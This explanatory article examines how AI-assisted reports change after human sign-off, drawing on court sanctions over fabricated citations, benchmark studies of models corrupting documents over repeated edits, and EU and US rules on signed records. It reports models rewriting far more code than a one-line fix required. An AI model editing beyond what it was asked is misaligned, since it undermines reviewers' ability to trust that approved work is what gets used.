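# Version control and re-approval when AI-assisted analysis changes after human sign-off

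## What does a sign-off cover, and how can the work change afterwards?

Version control is the practice of keeping successive versions of a document, dataset or program separate, so that people can tell which one they have and how it differs from the one before. It matters wherever people approve work, because others may go on to use a later version than the one approved. Re-approval means approving work again because it changed after the earlier approval. Drug manufacturers and software teams have written rules for this. AI tools that draft, summarise and recommend now raise the same problem in office work, where a report can pass through a model several times before anyone signs it, and again afterwards.

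In a hypothetical case, staff at a city council use an AI tool to draft a twelve-page report on the city's three smallest libraries. The report recommends closing one. On Monday, the head of libraries approves the report for Friday's council meeting.

### The terms

A *sign-off* is a named person's recorded approval of a piece of work for a stated purpose. Monday's entry, "approved for Friday's council meeting", is a sign-off, but it does not cover a press release that someone later writes from the same report. A nod in the corridor does not count as a sign-off because it leaves no record.

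A *version* is one fixed state of a document, dataset or system that people can tell apart from every other state, such as the libraries report as it stood at 4 p.m. on Monday. The name "the libraries report" doesn't identify a version because it fits every draft.

A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file's exact contents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes standard methods for computing hashes. According to its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), any change to the input will, with very high probability, produce a different hash. One of these methods, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash whether the file holds one page or a thousand. If someone alters a single digit in the libraries report on Tuesday, its hash will almost certainly no longer match Monday's. Comparing the two hashes won't show whether someone deleted a comma or reversed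 a recommendation.

An *audit trail* is a time-stamped record of who created, changed, reviewed or approved what, and why. For the libraries report, it might show that an analyst replaced the table of visitor numbers at 9:10 on Tuesday and gave "late returns from one branch" as the reason. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a narrower definition for drug manufacturing. Its non-binding question-and-answer guidance, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), defines an audit trail as a secure, computer-generated record from which someone can reconstruct how an electronic record was created, modified or deleted. NIST's glossary definition is broader and covers the whole sequence of events around an operation, from its start to its result, so approvals and releases fit more naturally under it. However, the trade publication TechTarget points out that a log can show that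 an approval happened without recording which evidence or which AI summary the approver had on screen.

A *stale approval* is a sign-off given to an earlier version than the one now in use. Monday's approval is stale if council members receive Tuesday's text. Programmers use the term on GitHub, a service for storing code and proposing changes to it. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that the service records the exact set of changes a reviewer approved. If a project has turned on the relevant setting and the changes are later altered, GitHub dismisses the approval as stale, and nobody can merge the work into the main code until someone approves it again. A stale approval does not imply that the new version is bad, only that nobody has signed it off. Tuesday's visitor numbers may well be better than Monday's.

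### What the signature means

People often sign a document without recording whether they wrote, reviewed or approved it. eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations on electronic records in FDA-regulated work, requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". These details must also appear on any screen display or printout of the record.

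That section lists the four meanings as examples and does not define them. In ordinary use, an author vouches that they produced the content. A reviewer has read it against some standard and reported what they found. An approver permits its use for a purpose. The responsible person answers for the result, whether or not they read every line. One person can fill all four roles, and in a small office usually does, which is partly why the differences go unnoticed until the work changes.

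A later edit affects each meaning of sign-off differently. Suppose the council's finance officer reviewed the cost table on Monday and an analyst replaced it on Tuesday. The finance officer did review a cost table, but her review gives no assurance about the one now in the report. It may still save time when she checks the new one, if she can see exactly which cells changed. Whether the permission to use the report still holds depends on what the head of libraries meant to permit.

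If a document doesn't say what each signer checked, nobody can tell whose check a later change has undone. A company wrote to the trade journal BioPharm International after an auditor objected to its documents, which often had up to ten reviewers. The documents gave the reviewers' names and titles but not what each person was supposed to review. The journal replied that the regulations give little detail on this. The European guidelines it quoted call only for "appropriate and authorised persons" to approve, sign and date documents containing instructions.

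### Five ways approved work changes

**A person edits the work.** An analyst corrects a figure in the shared file on Tuesday, but the file name, the title and the line "Approved, Monday" stay the same. Software teams treat this as a security problem as well as a quality problem. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), warns that if a project does not withdraw approvals after a change, a developer can get one piece of code approved and then submit another. This can happen innocently, when buggy code reaches the main branch without review, or maliciously, when an attacker adds dangerous code just before the merge. GitHub calls adding unapproved content to an approved proposal "hijacking". In an office, the innocent version is surely far more common, and the person who made the edit generally knows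 what they changed and can say so if asked.

**An AI tool edits or regenerates it.** Someone might ask the tool to shorten the summary on page one of a twelve-page document. The tool may edit only that passage, or it may regenerate the whole document, in which case any page could have changed. The headings, layout and tone can stay the same, so the person who asked sees the shorter summary they wanted and has little reason to reread the other pages. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested models that returned whole files and models with tools for targeted edits, and found that both introduced sparse but severe errors that a user can easily miss.

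**The data or the sources change.** This can happen in two ways, which call for different checks. The first is that the document is live. The FDA calls a record *dynamic* if a user can interact with its content, and *static* if the data are fixed, as on paper or in an image. Its example is a laboratory chart on which the user can move the baseline and reprocess the data, making the peaks appear smaller or larger. A spreadsheet with editable formulas is also dynamic. If the libraries report draws its visitor table from such a spreadsheet, the table can change on Wednesday without anyone opening the report, while the signature page and the text around the table stay the same.

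In the second case, the report does not change, and the PDF's hash still matches Monday's. But one branch has since corrected its visitor returns, so "the least used of the three" is no longer true. Checking the file alone cannot catch this. TechTarget describes a related trap, in which a customer's account looks active in one system while another holds a compliance block on it, so the answer depends on which system the AI tool checked. GitHub's setting covers part of the problem for code, since it can dismiss an approval because the surrounding code has changed, even when the author of the approved proposal has added nothing.

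**The model, the prompt or the document store changes.** An AI tool's output depends on the model, the prompt (the instructions it receives) and often a store of documents that it searches. A vendor can replace the model, a colleague can reword the prompt, and an administrator can add last year's budget to the store. Staff still see the same menu item, report template and notice that a human approves the output.

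Changing the model can change the work a good deal. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, gave 20 models the same short program with a one-line bug and collected five repairs from each. Among the models whose repairs all passed the program's tests, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. The newest releases did not consistently make smaller edits than the models they replaced, so an upgrade doesn't guarantee smaller edits. Records often miss a change of model. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a forum post on the EU's AI Act, imagines a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation, and asks whether the hospital could show six months later which model version had produced it. The post offers no data, but an organisation can check its own systems for this in an afternoon.

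**Someone sends the wrong file.** The approved version stays the same, but a different version goes out. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), decided by Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, a lawyer had filed a petition full of false citations, including one to a case that does not exist. He told the court that he normally has AI software research and write a first draft, then verifies every citation and revises the draft. He said he had done this and removed the fake citations, but had picked up the wrong version while making final edits and filed the AI's first draft. Drafts of the same petition usually share a title, case number and signature block, so he might not have noticed the mistake from the first page.

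The court treated this account as an allegation and referred him to the Florida Bar whether or not it was true. It held that filing the wrong draft did not excuse his failure to verify the citations in the document he filed. The court also read the version he said he had meant to file and found that it too left out the settled law against his client, so filing it would have avoided the invented cases but the petition would still have been deficient. Karl Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, draws a general lesson from the case in an opinion piece, *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. He argues that "human review" on a risk register can mean that the reviewer could see what mattered, that they had a way to verify it, or that their approval still applied to what the organisation used. On the lawyer's own account, the last of these failed because the draft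 he checked was not the one he filed.

### Approving an output and approving a system

The head of libraries approved a report. Earlier in the year, the council's IT department may have approved the tool that drafted it. People tend to confuse these approvals, and an organisation that has one may believe it has both.

The FDA guidance distinguishes validating a software platform from validating a workflow that runs on it. Its example is a drug manufacturer that runs production on a platform that also generates master production records, the documents that set out how to make a batch. Testing the platform shows that it meets its specifications, but not that a given master record contains the correct calculations. To show that, the manufacturer has to validate the particular workflow, meaning the steps and calculations the plant intends to use. The FDA likens this to reviewing a paper record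 before putting it into production. The amount of testing needed depends on the risk.

The council IT department's approval of the tool gives some reason to expect decent drafts, but it is no evidence that this report has the right visitor numbers. If the department tested the tool on meeting minutes, its approval is also weak evidence about how well the tool reports on library closures. Conversely, a sound report on Monday does not establish that the tool will produce a sound one next month.

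The two approvals also go out of date for different reasons. When an analyst edits the report by hand, the sign-off on the report becomes stale, but the approval of the tool is unaffected. When the vendor replaces the model on Wednesday, the approval of the tool becomes stale, but the sign-off on a report that already exists as a fixed file is unaffected because its words haven't changed since Monday. The new model starts to matter for that report once someone asks the tool to revise it. Where an organisation sends AI output straight to its users without anyone reading each item, the approval of the system is the only human approval, so any change to the model, the prompt or the document store directly affects it.

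### What AI adds to an old problem

People altered approved documents long before they had AI tools, but one difference now is how little effort a large change takes. A person who rewrites twelve pages by hand spends hours on it and remembers doing so. With an AI tool, the same rewrite takes one short request, and the person may think of it as tidying up.

The size of a request has also become a poor guide to the size of the change. To fix a one-line bug that Zhu and colleagues used as an illustration, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and data conversions that no test required. The result passed the same five tests as the one-line repair, so the test results alone would not have revealed the difference. The researchers found excess editing in many models, to varying degrees. Claude Opus 4.7 combined a high success rate with small edits, while a GPT-5.5 setting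 with a similar purpose exceeded the minimal repair by more than four times as much. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess by about a third. These were short Python functions with bugs that the researchers had planted, and a model may treat a committee report differently. Still, the finding is reason enough to compare the text before and after a "small" edit rather than rely on the edit's description.

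The work can also change when someone reruns the analysis, because an AI tool can give different answers even when the prompt, data and model are the same. A colleague who loses the approved file and runs the analysis again has therefore produced a new version.

Reading has not sped up as much as drafting. Hopkins describes a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but requires an experienced member of staff to spend fifteen minutes checking sources, correcting errors and making sure the right version goes out. He writes that the work has moved. If someone regenerates the document after the sign-off, much of that checking has to be repeated, often by the same few people.

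## How has reviewed work come to be changed unnoticed?

The best-documented cases come from American courts, where a judge who finds a false citation can order the lawyers to hand over their drafts and emails. A council that finds a wrong figure in a report will usually just correct it. Court records therefore show in unusual detail how a bad change got past the people who signed, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

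### Citations added by a supervisor

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, lawyers from the firm Butler Snow were defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a suit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. In May 2025 they filed two routine motions, one asking for permission to question Johnson under oath and the other asking the court to make him answer written questions and hand over documents. Together, the motions contained five false citations. Some named cases that did not exist, and others used the name of a real case unrelated to the point.

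William Cranford wrote the first draft of each motion and sent it to his two supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves returned the first motion on 7 May with revisions, including a string of citations that he had got from ChatGPT and had not looked up. Cranford read the revisions for grammar and typing errors, merged them into a final draft and got Reeves's approval. Cranford signed and filed the motion the same day without checking the new citations or knowing where they came from.

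One more person, Lunsford, looked at the second motion. Cranford circulated it on a Saturday morning, and Reeves sent it back at about 2:45 a.m. on Sunday with another false citation from ChatGPT in it. Cranford again tidied the text and sent it to both supervisors that evening for final approval. Lunsford replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. He later told the court that he had scanned the facts and the bold headings but had not looked closely at the legal authorities, because Reeves had already been through the document. Cranford filed the motion on Monday, 12 May. (Lunsford's declaration dates his exchange with Cranford to 18 May, evidently a slip for 11 May.)

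Cranford told the court that Reeves's edits to the first motion had arrived in redline, with the additions marked, and that his edits to the second had arrived as plain text. The false citations got through both times. Cranford could see which words were new in the first motion but did not check them, because he did not usually check citations that his supervisors added. Lunsford described the same custom from the supervisor's side, saying that whoever added an authority was expected to make sure it was right and that he would not have expected Cranford to check a senior lawyer's additions.

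Each of these approvals applied to the current version of the motion. Reeves approved the first motion with his own additions already in it, and Lunsford had the revised text of the second when he replied. Both approvals would have satisfied an office rule requiring a new sign-off for every version. But nobody checked the new citations. Reeves was supposed to be reviewing Cranford's work. When he added to it, he became an author too, and nobody reviewed his additions.

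In a response filed on 15 May, Johnson's lawyers said they could not match the citations to real cases and suggested that AI might have invented them. The court also searched for each citation, found no matching cases, and gave the Butler Snow lawyers a weekend to explain.

In July, Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to give a copy of her decision to the client, the opposing lawyers and the judge in every pending case they had. She found the conduct of all three "tantamount to bad faith", although Cranford and Lunsford had not known that ChatGPT was used. She did not punish two other lawyers whose names appeared on the motions. One had received the drafts by email but had not worked on them, and Cranford had put the other's name in the signature block by mistake.

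The firm pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points, so the motions had not misstated the law. Manasco refused to reduce the sanctions because she attributed this to luck and thought lesser sanctions would encourage lawyers who already felt sure of their conclusion to use AI without checking its output.

Butler Snow's policy should have prevented this. Since June 2023, it had required lawyers to get written permission before using such tools for research and to check the results in full by ordinary methods. Reeves admitted breaking it. In its first response to the court, the firm promised that someone would also confirm before each filing that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. Its general counsel told the court that the firm needed to make clear to junior lawyers that anyone who signs a filing must verify it, even when a senior colleague sent it. Both checks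 apply to the finished document, so they can catch a late addition regardless of who made it.

### The wrong draft

In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case, federal judge Nina Wang (2025) dealt with lawyers who claimed to have filed a different document from the one they had checked. On 25 February 2025, Mike Lindell's lawyers, Christopher Kachouroff and Jennifer DeMaster, filed a brief with nearly thirty defective citations. When Wang questioned him at a hearing 55 days later, Kachouroff said that he had drafted the brief himself, "and then we ran it through AI". He had left it to DeMaster to check the citations after that.

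On 25 April the two lawyers gave a fuller written explanation. They said they had removed the doubtful citations but then filed an earlier draft by mistake. The document they filed had "final" in its name twice, "FINAL MIL 2025.02.24 Coomer Defs Opp to MIL (jd) (final revisions)", while the one they said they had meant to file was called "2025.02.24 Coomer Defs Opp to MIL2 (jd) – copy".

DeMaster added that the last edit to either file had been to the wrong one. The edit took six minutes and was made to fill in a date and correct the name of the court. A small clerical edit like that makes the older text the most recently saved file, so people who pick the latest file in a folder will pick the wrong one.

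Wang compared this account with the emails, the drafts and the data in the court's filing system. At 5:08 p.m. on the day before the filing, DeMaster had emailed Kachouroff the "(final revisions)" file and a citation report from Westlaw, a legal research service. Kachouroff declared that he had printed the drafts and closely reviewed the final version. But the file DeMaster sent him was substantially the same as the brief they filed and had the same errors, including citations to three cases that do not exist. The record contained no later email between them with the "correct" version attached, and nothing written at the time about any edits after 5:08.

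The "correct" version raised doubts of its own. According to notes attached to it, someone worked on changes on 24 April and finished them on 25 April, two months after the filing and between Wang's order to explain the errors and the lawyers' reply. Wang assumed that the lawyers would call the dates a typing error. The heading named the court as the "District of Cite District", a mistake that was not in either of the other drafts. The text still misdescribed several cases and repeated two errors that Wang had not mentioned at the hearing.

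The Westlaw report did not help the lawyers either. DeMaster had run it on the "(final revisions)" file, so even a flawless report would not have been evidence that anyone had checked the citations in the "correct" file.

Wang was not persuaded that the correct version had been ready to file in February, because she found the lawyers' account contradictory and unsupported. She did not go as far as finding that they had written it afterwards. She ordered Kachouroff and his firm to pay $3,000 jointly, and DeMaster to pay $3,000 separately. Kachouroff had argued that the brief did not reflect his usual practice, but Wang noted that a week after her order to explain, the same two lawyers had filed corrections in a Wisconsin case to remove citations to other non-existent cases. Kachouroff said it was an "inadvertent mistake" that anyone could make and planned to appeal, according to ABA Journal's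 *Lawyers for MyPillow CEO sanctioned over fake citations and draft brief explanation*.

In an order of 25 March 2026, reported in The Gazette's *Finger pushing* (2026), Wang returned to the wrong-draft explanation and wrote that she could not ignore "this reoccurring conduct" merely because the trial was over. A second sanction over flawed citations followed, according to the headline of Colorado Politics' *Mike Lindell’s lawyer sanctioned again over flawed case citations* (2026). It was $5,000, according to Reason's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell*.

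The Florida lawyer in *JMOR Properties* gave the same explanation for the invented cases in his petition. In both disputes, the judges read the version that supposedly should have been filed and found it deficient too. At most, someone filed the wrong version after a poor check, so neither dispute is a clear example of a filing mistake undoing a sound review. They are better evidence that outsiders can't tell an honest mix-up from an invented one unless somebody recorded at the time which file they had checked.

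### How common are such failures?

Lawyers look up their opponents' citations, so a false one has a fair chance of being found. A council member is much less likely to notice that an analyst altered a table of visitor numbers after the head of libraries approved it. Court cases therefore cannot show how often such problems occur in offices in general, and they probably can't show how often they occur in law firms.

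After the hearing in the Alabama case, Butler Snow reviewed every filing since April 2023 in which the lawyers involved had appeared, in all of Alabama's federal courts and the appeals court above them. It also paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to repeat the review independently. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers verified more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. They found no other fabricated citations and no citations to real sources that were irrelevant to the point.

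The two bad motions were exceptional for this group, although they came from a routine habit. Lunsford told the court that the habit had seemed safe because the citations he or Reeves added to other people's drafts nearly always came from earlier briefs, so they already knew the cases existed. Manasco criticised the practice, but the Morgan Lewis count suggests that it had not put invented cases into earlier filings. It failed when one of the supervisors began taking his additions from a source that makes things up, and Cranford could not tell from the page that the source had changed.

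### Measuring what an AI edit damages

Court files rarely show whether an AI tool or a person made a given change. Researchers can tell in an experiment, because they have the original document and know what should have stayed the same.

Laban and colleagues built a test of this kind called DELEGATE-52. It has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. Each environment starts from a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens found online (a token is a word or part of a word). It also includes five to ten editing tasks and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the tasks do not require.

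Edits are hard to score without a written correct answer, so the researchers paired every task with one that reverses it. In one accounting example, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a fresh session, it merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the final ledger is equivalent to the original, so anything lost or altered is an error the model introduced.

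Let *s* be the original document and *ŝ* the version that comes back after this round trip. A similarity function, sim(*s*, *ŝ*), scores the pair from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two have the same content. The researchers ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits, starting each one from whatever the last had produced. The score after *k* edits is the similarity between the original and the version that exists after *k*/2 round trips:

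RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*ₖ⸝₂)

The similarity function differs by field because comparing raw text would lower the score for harmless rewording and could miss a disastrous change to one digit. For recipes, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them at 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Simpler methods, including asking GPT 5.4 to judge how similar two documents were, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in these detailed scores, so a chatbot's answer to "did anything important change?" is weak evidence.

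The researchers tested 19 models from six families. The table gives scores, multiplied by 100, for six of the models. The last column shows how many runs had at least one *critical failure*, which they define as a loss of ten points or more in a single round trip.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure by edit 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
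| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 60.7% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The best three models lost about a quarter of the content on average over 20 edits, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. A high early score did not guarantee a high final score. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1, but finished at 48.3 and 64.1. A team that tried a tool on only one or two edits before adopting it would not have seen this difference.

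### How the damage arrives

In individual runs, the document came back almost perfect from many round trips, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These critical failures accounted for about 80% of all the damage, although the averages suggest a gradual decline with each edit. The stronger models also made small errors, and did better mainly because their large failures came later and less often.

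For work that someone has already signed off, the first round trip matters most because it is closest to a single late edit. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6.5%. If every round trip had carried the same independent risk of 13.9%, about 78% of GPT 5.4's runs would have failed at least once by the tenth, but only 55.2% did. Some combinations of document and task are probably much riskier than others, so several clean edits to one report are weak evidence that edits to the next will be clean.

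In an analysis of GPT 5.2, edits that restructured a whole document, such as splitting and merging it or sorting its contents into categories, did more damage than local edits, such as changing a piece of text. Reorganizing the libraries report by cost instead of by branch is therefore riskier than correcting a branch's name.

Longer documents also fare worse, and the effect of length grows as edits add up. For each extra 1,000 tokens of document, GPT 5.4 scored about 0.7 points lower after two edits and 3.6 points lower after 20. At 8,000 tokens, which might be about the length of a twelve-page report, it scored 94.1 after two edits and 67.4 after 20. Removing irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8, so there is a case for giving the tool only the document that needs editing.

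Better models also damage documents in a way that is harder to see. The researchers separated deletion, where items disappear, from corruption, where an item is still there but wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted items, while the strongest mostly corrupted them. If a model deletes a section from the libraries report, someone may notice that the page count has fallen or that the contents list no longer matches. If it changes 41,000 visits to 14,000, the page count and contents list stay the same. Separate evidence covers whether reviewers catch such changes when they look again.

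Zhu and colleagues counted how much text a model changed, and found that many models rewrote far more of a short Python program than the bug required. In DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues scored how much of the content survived. Python was the safest field in that experiment, and 17 of the 19 models handled it without loss. The two results are compatible because a model can rewrite sixty lines of code and leave the program working as before. A model can also make a ledger wrong by changing one figure, so the length of a list of changes is a poor measure of the harm they do.

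Outside code, performance varied by field. The researchers called a model "ready" in a field if it still scored at least 98 after 20 edits. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. Earnings statements and recipes were among the harder fields. Models did much worse in a smaller test on images, where none of the nine scored above 65 after only two edits. That is a reason to compare a chart or diagram with the original after an AI tool has edited it, even if the request was only to change the colours.

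### Do better tools prevent it?

Many AI products now edit a sentence by searching for the passage and replacing it, or by running a short program that does so, instead of retyping the whole document. This should leave the rest of the document unchanged. Laban and colleagues tested four GPT models with and without tools for reading files, writing files and running code. After 20 edits, all four scored lower with the tools, by about six points on average. GPT 5.4 scored 71.5 without them and 68.3 with them.

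This is probably the most disputed result in Laban and colleagues' paper. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, the developer Simon Willison objected that reading a file and writing it out again is the same retyping with an extra step. He has a point, although the models could also run code. GPT 5.4 did so for 45% of its edits and wrote the files out itself for another 49%, so the test covered both targeted edits and wholesale rewriting. The researchers described their set-up as basic, and they deliberately left out tasks that a short program could finish alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet. The result is good evidence that giving a model tools does not make it use them for careful edits, but weak evidence about a product designed to change only the selected paragraph.

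The same three researchers answered some of the wider criticism in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). They called the benchmark a stress test for work with little human checking between steps, and wrote that it did not measure whether users got what they wanted. They put the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 edits, and at under 1% on average for Python. They wrote that current products can reduce the damage with verification loops and field-specific tools. That is plausible, but they give no figures for how much these measures help, and Microsoft sells such products.

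Some features of the test probably make the results look worse than they would be in office work. Few people restructure a document 20 times without reading it, and each round trip combines the errors of two edits. Other features probably make the results look better. The test's instructions were complete and clear, whereas people at work give vague requests and correct them over several messages, which tends to lower a model's performance. Many working documents are also longer than the ones in the test. The test does not cover the most common request, to shorten something, because every task had to be reversible and nobody can recover the full text from a summary.

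The scores will date quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5. Later models may do better still, so these figures are not a reliable guide to the tool an office has now. The pattern of rare, large losses has been steadier. Critical failures made up at least 80% of the damage for all 19 models, including the three best.

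## What do rules on signed records require when the content changes?

If an analyst changes an approved report, the approval line stays in place unless a person or a program removes it. Medicines regulators have written rules for this because drug manufacturers have to sign many of their records, and an inspector may read them years later. The rules differ on what happens to the signature and the old content, and on whether anyone has to give a reason for the change.

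Rules on signed records follow three patterns, which a single rulebook can combine. A rule can *lock* the record so nobody can change it after signing. It can *void* the signature, so people can still edit the record but the edited version no longer counts as signed. Or it can require people to *append* the change, with a name and a date, and keep the earlier content readable.

### Locking and voiding in the European draft

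*Annex 11* of the European Union's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines covers computerised systems. EU inspectors and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, have drafted a new version, which went out for comment in July 2025. Clause 13.8 of the draft says companies should either prevent any changes to a signed record or make sure that a record changed after signing will "clearly appear as unsigned".

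Suppose the council applied this clause to its libraries report. Under the first option, the analyst who wants to replace the visitor table on Tuesday can't edit the approved file and has to make a new one, which starts without a signature. Under the second option, she can edit the file, but the line "Approved, Monday" disappears or is marked as no longer valid. Either way, Tuesday's text can't go to the council looking as if the head of libraries had approved it.

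The options differ in what happens to Monday's text. A locked file still contains it on Friday, exactly as the head of libraries approved it. Voiding the signature doesn't preserve the text, so the analyst may overwrite it. An office that voids signatures also needs a way to recover the earlier version, to see what the lapsed approval covered.

Clause 13.8 has no exception for small changes. Correcting a branch's name would void the signature, just as reversing the recommendation would. In the Lindell case, the six-minute edit that filled in a date and corrected the name of the court would also void the signature. The rule is easy to automate because a computer only has to detect that something changed, but people will sometimes have to sign again because a comma changed.

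Clause 13.8 does not itself stop anyone from using an unsigned record. The draft's section on signatures applies only where GMP already requires a signature, so a drug manufacturer with an unsigned batch record would be breaking that existing requirement. A council that copied only clause 13.8 could still send out a report marked "unsigned".

The draft also says that signers should prove their identity again when they sign, even if they have already logged in, and that where applicable the system should ask whether they are signing as reviewer or approver. The signature should show the person's full name and username, their role where relevant, the meaning of the signature, and the date and time. An AI tool working in a colleague's open session therefore couldn't sign for her without her password, which the draft says she should keep from all other users.

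### Ink signatures on electronic files

Many organisations still sign a printed signature page in ink and keep the document itself as a file. Nothing connects the two, so someone can change the file after the page is signed. The draft calls this arrangement a hybrid solution and says companies should be highly certain that any change to the file will invalidate the signature. It suggests calculating a hash of the file and printing it on the signature page.

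For the libraries report, a clerk would compute the file's hash on Monday and print it above the signature line. On Friday, someone would compute the hash of the file about to go out and compare it with the printed one. If the two match, the ink signature almost certainly belongs to that file; if not, it belongs to another version.

A computer system can remove a signature as soon as someone edits the record, but a hash printed on paper reveals a change only when someone compares it with the hash of the current file. That comparison can also give false alarms, because saving a word-processor file can alter hidden details, such as the time of the last save, and so change the hash even when the visible text is the same. Producing a fixed PDF for signature avoids most of these false alarms.

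Roche staff interviewed in Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* also see handoffs between paper and electronic records as a source of friction. An office that can sign documents electronically in the system where it keeps them has little reason to add such a handoff.

### Keeping the old content and the reason

The draft uses the append pattern for the history of a record. Its clause on audit trails lists what the system should capture for each change:

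- the user who made it, with their role if they can have more than one
- what changed, including the old value and the new one
- the date and time, with the time zone if applicable
- the reason, which the system should ask for whenever someone replaces an old value

The system should record all this when the change happens, not at the end of the process. No user should be able to edit the log. If anyone can switch it off, it should be an administrator who takes no part in the manufacturing work, and the log should record that it was switched off.

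A log like this would have settled much of the argument in the Lindell case, because it would have shown when and in which file each edit took place.

The clause works best for single values. If a technician changes a weight from 200 to 240 and enters "misread the scale", a reader can see the whole change and judge the reason. This is harder when an AI tool regenerates a twelve-page report. The log could accurately record Monday's full text as the old value, Tuesday's full text as the new one, and "shortened the summary" as the reason. If a visitor figure on page nine had also changed, a reader would need a program that compares the two texts to find it.

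The recorded reason for a change is also less informative when an AI tool makes the edit. Someone who asked for a shorter summary may honestly record that request as the reason and still misdescribe what the tool changed.

### Looking at the log before release

Under the draft, someone not directly involved in the work should review the audit trail. The review should take place before the company releases the batch, unless the company can justify the risk of finding an unwarranted change later. The results should be available to the Qualified Person, who certifies the batch for release. The draft states that reading every entry may not be effective and that companies should concentrate on changes to critical processes or data. It describes checking the reason for a change as a key part of the review.

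At the council, a colleague who had not worked on the libraries report would look through the changes made since Monday before it went out on Friday. She might not know whether the new visitor table was right, but she would see that someone had replaced it and could ask the finance officer to check it.

Butler Snow lacked an independent reviewer, since Matthew Reeves had added the false citations to a draft he was meant to review. A reviewer who had no part in the drafting might have caught them if the firm had required checks on a supervisor's additions. But the firm's custom was to trust those additions, and a reviewer who followed it would have missed the false citations too.

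Under the draft, once the process is complete (for example, when a product has been released), the company should lock the data and the audit trail against change or deletion for as long as it has to keep them. It can either make them read-only where they are or move them to an archive. If it moves them, it should verify that the copy is intact, for instance with a checksum, before deleting the originals.

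An archive can be locked without reducing its records to flat files. The draft says that "flat and locked files are not acceptable" as electronic copies of system data, because an inspector has to be able to search and sort the data. A PDF of the libraries report is therefore a good record of what the head of libraries approved but a poor record of how the report was edited.

### What is in force now

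The draft has not replaced the current Annex 11. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an industry conference in April that the drafting group had classified around 2,900 comments on the draft but still had to review them in detail. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for giving the European Commission a final text. On 25 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online still described the revision as a work in progress. The wording of clause 13.8 could change, so a company that builds a system around it now takes some risk.

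Manufacturers of human medicines still work under the European Commission's *Annex 11* of 2011. It says that electronic signatures should have the same effect within the company as handwritten ones, include the date and time, and "be permanently linked to their respective record". It doesn't say what happens to the signature if the record changes. A system that leaves an approval attached to text that was changed after signing could arguably satisfy the words "permanently linked", although the record would mislead readers.

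The 2011 text relies more on making changes visible. Companies should be able to print copies of records that support batch release, showing whether any data has changed since the original entry. They should consider, based on a risk assessment, building in an audit trail, and should document the reason when they change or delete GMP-relevant data. A careful reader can therefore find out that a signed record has changed, but must judge for themselves whether the signature is still valid.

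American rules have a similar gap. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that FDA rules require. Section 11.70 requires signatures to be linked to their records so that people cannot cut out, copy or otherwise transfer the signatures by ordinary means to falsify a record. This addresses moving a signature to another record, but it does not make a signature lapse when someone edits the record it was meant for.

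Section 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that records the date and time of operator entries and actions that create, modify or delete records. Changes must not obscure earlier information. This is the append pattern again, but the section does not require a reason for the change. The FDA's non-binding guidance on data integrity describes an audit trail as also covering the "why" of a record.

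| Rule | Signature after a change | Earlier content | Reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission, 2011 text | Stays linked to the record, and no clause withdraws it | An audit trail, depending on a risk assessment | Documented when GMP-relevant data changes |
| PIC/S, 2025 draft | The record can't change, or it appears unsigned | An audit trail with the old and new values | The system asks for it and stores it |
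| US 21 CFR Part 11 | Stays linked to the record, and no clause withdraws it | A change must not obscure it | Not required by section 11.10(e) |

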